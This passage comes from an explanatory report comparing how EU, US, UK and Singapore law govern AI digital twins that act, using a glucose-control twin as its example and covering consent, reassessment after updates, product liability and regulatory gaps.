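One AI Act duty already applies. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that since August 2026, providers must ensure people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule does not cover agents that communicate only with other machines. The glucose twin would need a notice for its conversations with the patient, but not for its commands to the pump.

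### Consent in law and in E2

E2 forbids the twin to send data without valid consent. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is looser in one respect, because it also allows the use of health data on other legal grounds, such as the provision of healthcare by professionals bound to secrecy. If the clinic relied on the healthcare ground from the start, the twin could lawfully send readings after the patient objected, even though doing so would violate E2.

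This helps with the conflict between E2 and E3 over alerts. The GDPR also allows the use of health data to protect someone's life when that person is physically or legally unable to consent, so an alert about an unconscious patient would probably be lawful. A patient who is awake and has refused to share data is a harder case. The operator should not simply switch to another legal ground once the patient withdraws consent, so it needs to choose a ground for alerts in advance and tell the patient.

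The EU may change some of these rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

US federal law is even looser. HIPAA, the health privacy law, lets a clinic share a patient's data for treatment without written authorisation, and may not cover a device company that sells directly to patients. Such a company may instead be subject to a Federal Trade Commission rule that requires it to notify customers if it discloses their health data without authorisation. So in both places, part of E2 is an ethical choice by the twin's makers that goes beyond what the law requires.

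### What a model update triggers

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. Under the Commission's *Recital 128*, changes such as a new operating system or software architecture may require a new assessment.

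If the glucose twin adjusts its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity every night, within limits the maker wrote down beforehand, the adjustments should fall within the exception. Replacing the forecasting model with a different kind of network probably would not. A reconstructive twin, which creates new categories, is very hard to fit within the exception because its maker cannot specify categories that do not exist yet. Medical-device law applies separately, and the notified body must approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of a class III device.

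The US has a similar arrangement. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The maker can then release changes without a new application if they follow the plan. FDA guidance allows for automatic changes and for versions that differ between patients, so the nightly adjustment could qualify. A change to a cleared device that falls outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

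These plans make sense for a twin that changes too often for anyone to reassess it each time, but they make the plan's test extremely important. If a plan accepts any new model with a lower forecast error, it could approve one that has stopped forecasting lows because the old model kept preventing them.

Both systems also respond mainly to changes in the device. If the patient starts a new medicine and the software stays the same, the forecasts can get much worse without triggering a new assessment. The maker would have to notice the decline through its monitoring.

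### Who answers for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Under the directive, an injured patient must show that the twin was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Several of its rules suit a twin well. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. The manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by later updates or by a failure to supply necessary safety updates, if these are within its control. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or the product breaks mandatory safety rules, which gives the manufacturer a good reason to keep logs.

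The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If a bad forecast causes dangerously low blood sugar, the patient probably has a claim. If the twin leaks data, the patient would usually have to claim under the GDPR instead. If the twin gives insulin that the patient refused and the insulin helps, the directive probably provides no compensation, even though the patient has been seriously wronged.

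A claim against a careless clinic depends on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

In the US, liability mostly depends on state law and on how strictly the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state claims about the safety of a device cleared as equivalent to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval blocks many such claims. A patient harmed by a class II glucose twin would generally have a better chance of suing than one harmed by a twin with full premarket approval. A doctor who prescribed or configured the twin carelessly could also face a malpractice claim.

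### The UK and Singapore

The UK has no general AI statute. In Great Britain, the glucose twin would come under the 2002 medical-device regulations, which the government strengthened in 2025 with new duties to monitor devices after sale. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it predates modern software, and it is unclear how far it covers a program sold by itself. The Law Commission began reviewing product liability in 2025.

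Parliament's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows what a specific rule for a system that acts on its own could look like. Under the Act, a self-driving car must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for many driving offences while the car drives itself. A similar rule for glucose twins would make one company responsible in advance, so the patient would not have to work out whether the sensor, the forecast or the pump was at fault.

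The UK's most explicit proposal about digital twins is *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, an outline by Onwurah, a Member of Parliament, of a bill for September 2026. It would ban creating digital twins of people without their explicit consent. The provisional definition covers replicas that simulate someone's appearance or cognitive performance and have characteristics such as speech, personality or preferences. This would include an AI stand-in for a patient but probably not a model of the patient's glucose. The bill would regulate whether a company may create the stand-in, but not what the stand-in may decide. Bills introduced this way rarely become law.

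The government's National Digital Twin Programme also has an ethics framework, which academics at Loughborough University helped create. Because the framework was made for a government programme, it does not bind a private company that sells a twin.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users to act responsibly. Recommended measures include restricting an agent's access to tools and data, requiring human approval at important points, and testing and monitoring the agent. The framework applies more directly than any of the statutes above to twins that take actions. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

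### The Bath policy brief

In November 2026 the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research published the brief *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?* It covers twins of buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites, and draws on an event for experts from universities, industry and government. The university's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026) summarises the results.

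Participants identified poor data, models that nobody checks against the real asset, overreliance on automated outputs and a lack of skills as sources of risk. They saw these as failures of the whole system, not as isolated technical faults. The brief recommends that:

- government and standards bodies set minimum requirements for data and clarify legal and operational accountability;
- the strictest rules apply where wrong outputs could cost lives, cut off essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage;
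- asset owners keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their models against the real assets;
- researchers, funders and professional bodies help to develop practical safeguards and the necessary skills.

This is informed opinion from one event, so it is better evidence of practitioners' worries than of how often twins fail. The announcement's examples are also twins that inform people, such as one that helps the Isle of Wight's council and emergency services test how floods and landslips could cut off roads.

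Even so, the brief identifies a real weakness, since a glucose twin has a device regulator but no equivalent UK body approves a twin of a bridge or a castle. If bad advice from a twin led to the loss of a historic building, the Consumer Protection Act might not help either, because it covers property damage only if the property is ordinarily for private use. The owner would then have to rely on contracts or prove negligence. Regularly checking the twin against the real asset would also address the problem of the asset changing while the software stays the same.

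### What each instrument covers

In the table, "general duty" means a broad requirement that a regulator or court could apply to the point. "Silent" means the instrument has no rule on it.

| Instrument | Covers twins that act? | Evidence before deployment | Blocking of prohibited acts in operation | Reassessment after change | Named responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from 2027 and 2028) | Yes, if high-risk | Required | General duty, plus a recital on built-in constraints | Required, except for changes planned in advance | Provider and deployer |
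| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Yes, in machinery | Required | Required for acts beyond the machine's defined task | Required for unplanned changes that add risk | Manufacturer, or whoever makes the change |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, including closed-loop devices | Required, with clinical evidence | General duty to reduce risk | Required for significant changes | Manufacturer |
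| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, as products | Silent | Silent, but a missing safeguard could be a defect | Silent, but liability can continue after updates | Manufacturer, with others in some cases |
| US FDA device rules | Yes, as devices | Required | General duty to control risk | Required for significant changes outside an approved plan | Manufacturer |
| British medical-device regulations | Yes, as devices | Required | General duty to reduce risk | Required for significant changes | Manufacturer |
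| Singapore's agentic AI framework (voluntary) | Yes, as AI agents | Recommended | Recommends limits on tools and access | General advice to keep testing and monitoring | The organisation using the agent |
| ISO and IEC twin standards (voluntary) | Yes, in broad terms | Silent in their stated scope | Silent in their stated scope | Silent in their stated scope | Silent in their stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Yes, as AI systems | General duty to assess risks | General duty to monitor, but not to block | General duty to monitor | The organisation assigns responsibility |
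| NIST IR 8356 (advisory) | As a security concern | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Industrial AI Agent Manifesto and Digital Twin System Framework (voluntary) | Yes | More safety measures for more autonomy | A check before every action | A controlled process for learned changes | Silent in the ten laws |
| Principles from the Singapore meeting (non-binding) | Yes, as AI agents | Release criteria | Independent checks and a way to interrupt, but no explicit block | Criteria for updates | General call for human oversight |

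The case for relying on general law is strong on evidence before deployment and on naming a responsible party, at least for regulated products. The case for specific rules is strongest on blocking, because the clearest requirements there are in voluntary texts and the Machinery Regulation's limit is narrow.

### The gaps

On several points there is no specific rule, but a general duty could apply:

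- *An enforcer for E1.* Neither medical-device law nor the AI Act expressly requires one. A notified body could still insist on one if the maker had no other convincing way to reduce the risk.
- *Changes in the target system.* The duty to monitor should reveal the effects of a new medicine or an ageing sensor, but the AI Act sets no general limit on how much accuracy a twin may lose or how quickly its maker must notice.
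- *Harm from several twins.* The AI Act will require providers to analyse interactions where relevant. It does not expressly require anyone to test all of a hospital's twins together before use, and if none of them is defective, the Product Liability Directive makes no one liable for what they do jointly.
- *Refusal of treatment.* Device law has no specific rule for the refusals that E3 covers. The general right of competent adults to refuse treatment could bind a doctor who configures the twin to ignore refusals, but it is less clear how it applies to the manufacturer.

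Elsewhere, the law is silent or leaves the twin out:

- *Formal verification.* None of the statutes discussed here requires a proof that a twin obeys its constraints, however small and easy to verify the relevant component is.
- *Older twins.* The AI Act's exemption for twins already on the market covers the rules on logs, oversight and fundamental rights, so only other laws would protect the patient.
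- *Oversight at home.* If a patient uses a twin privately and no clinic is involved, the AI Act gives nobody the deployer's duty to assign a trained overseer. The manufacturer's duties remain, but it may not be watching at three in the morning.
- *Advice from AI stand-ins.* In England, only an adult human can hold a power of attorney for someone's health decisions, so a stand-in cannot decide for an unconscious patient that way. But no statute discussed here tells the human attorney how much weight to give a stand-in's prediction, or how accurate it must be before a hospital may consult it.
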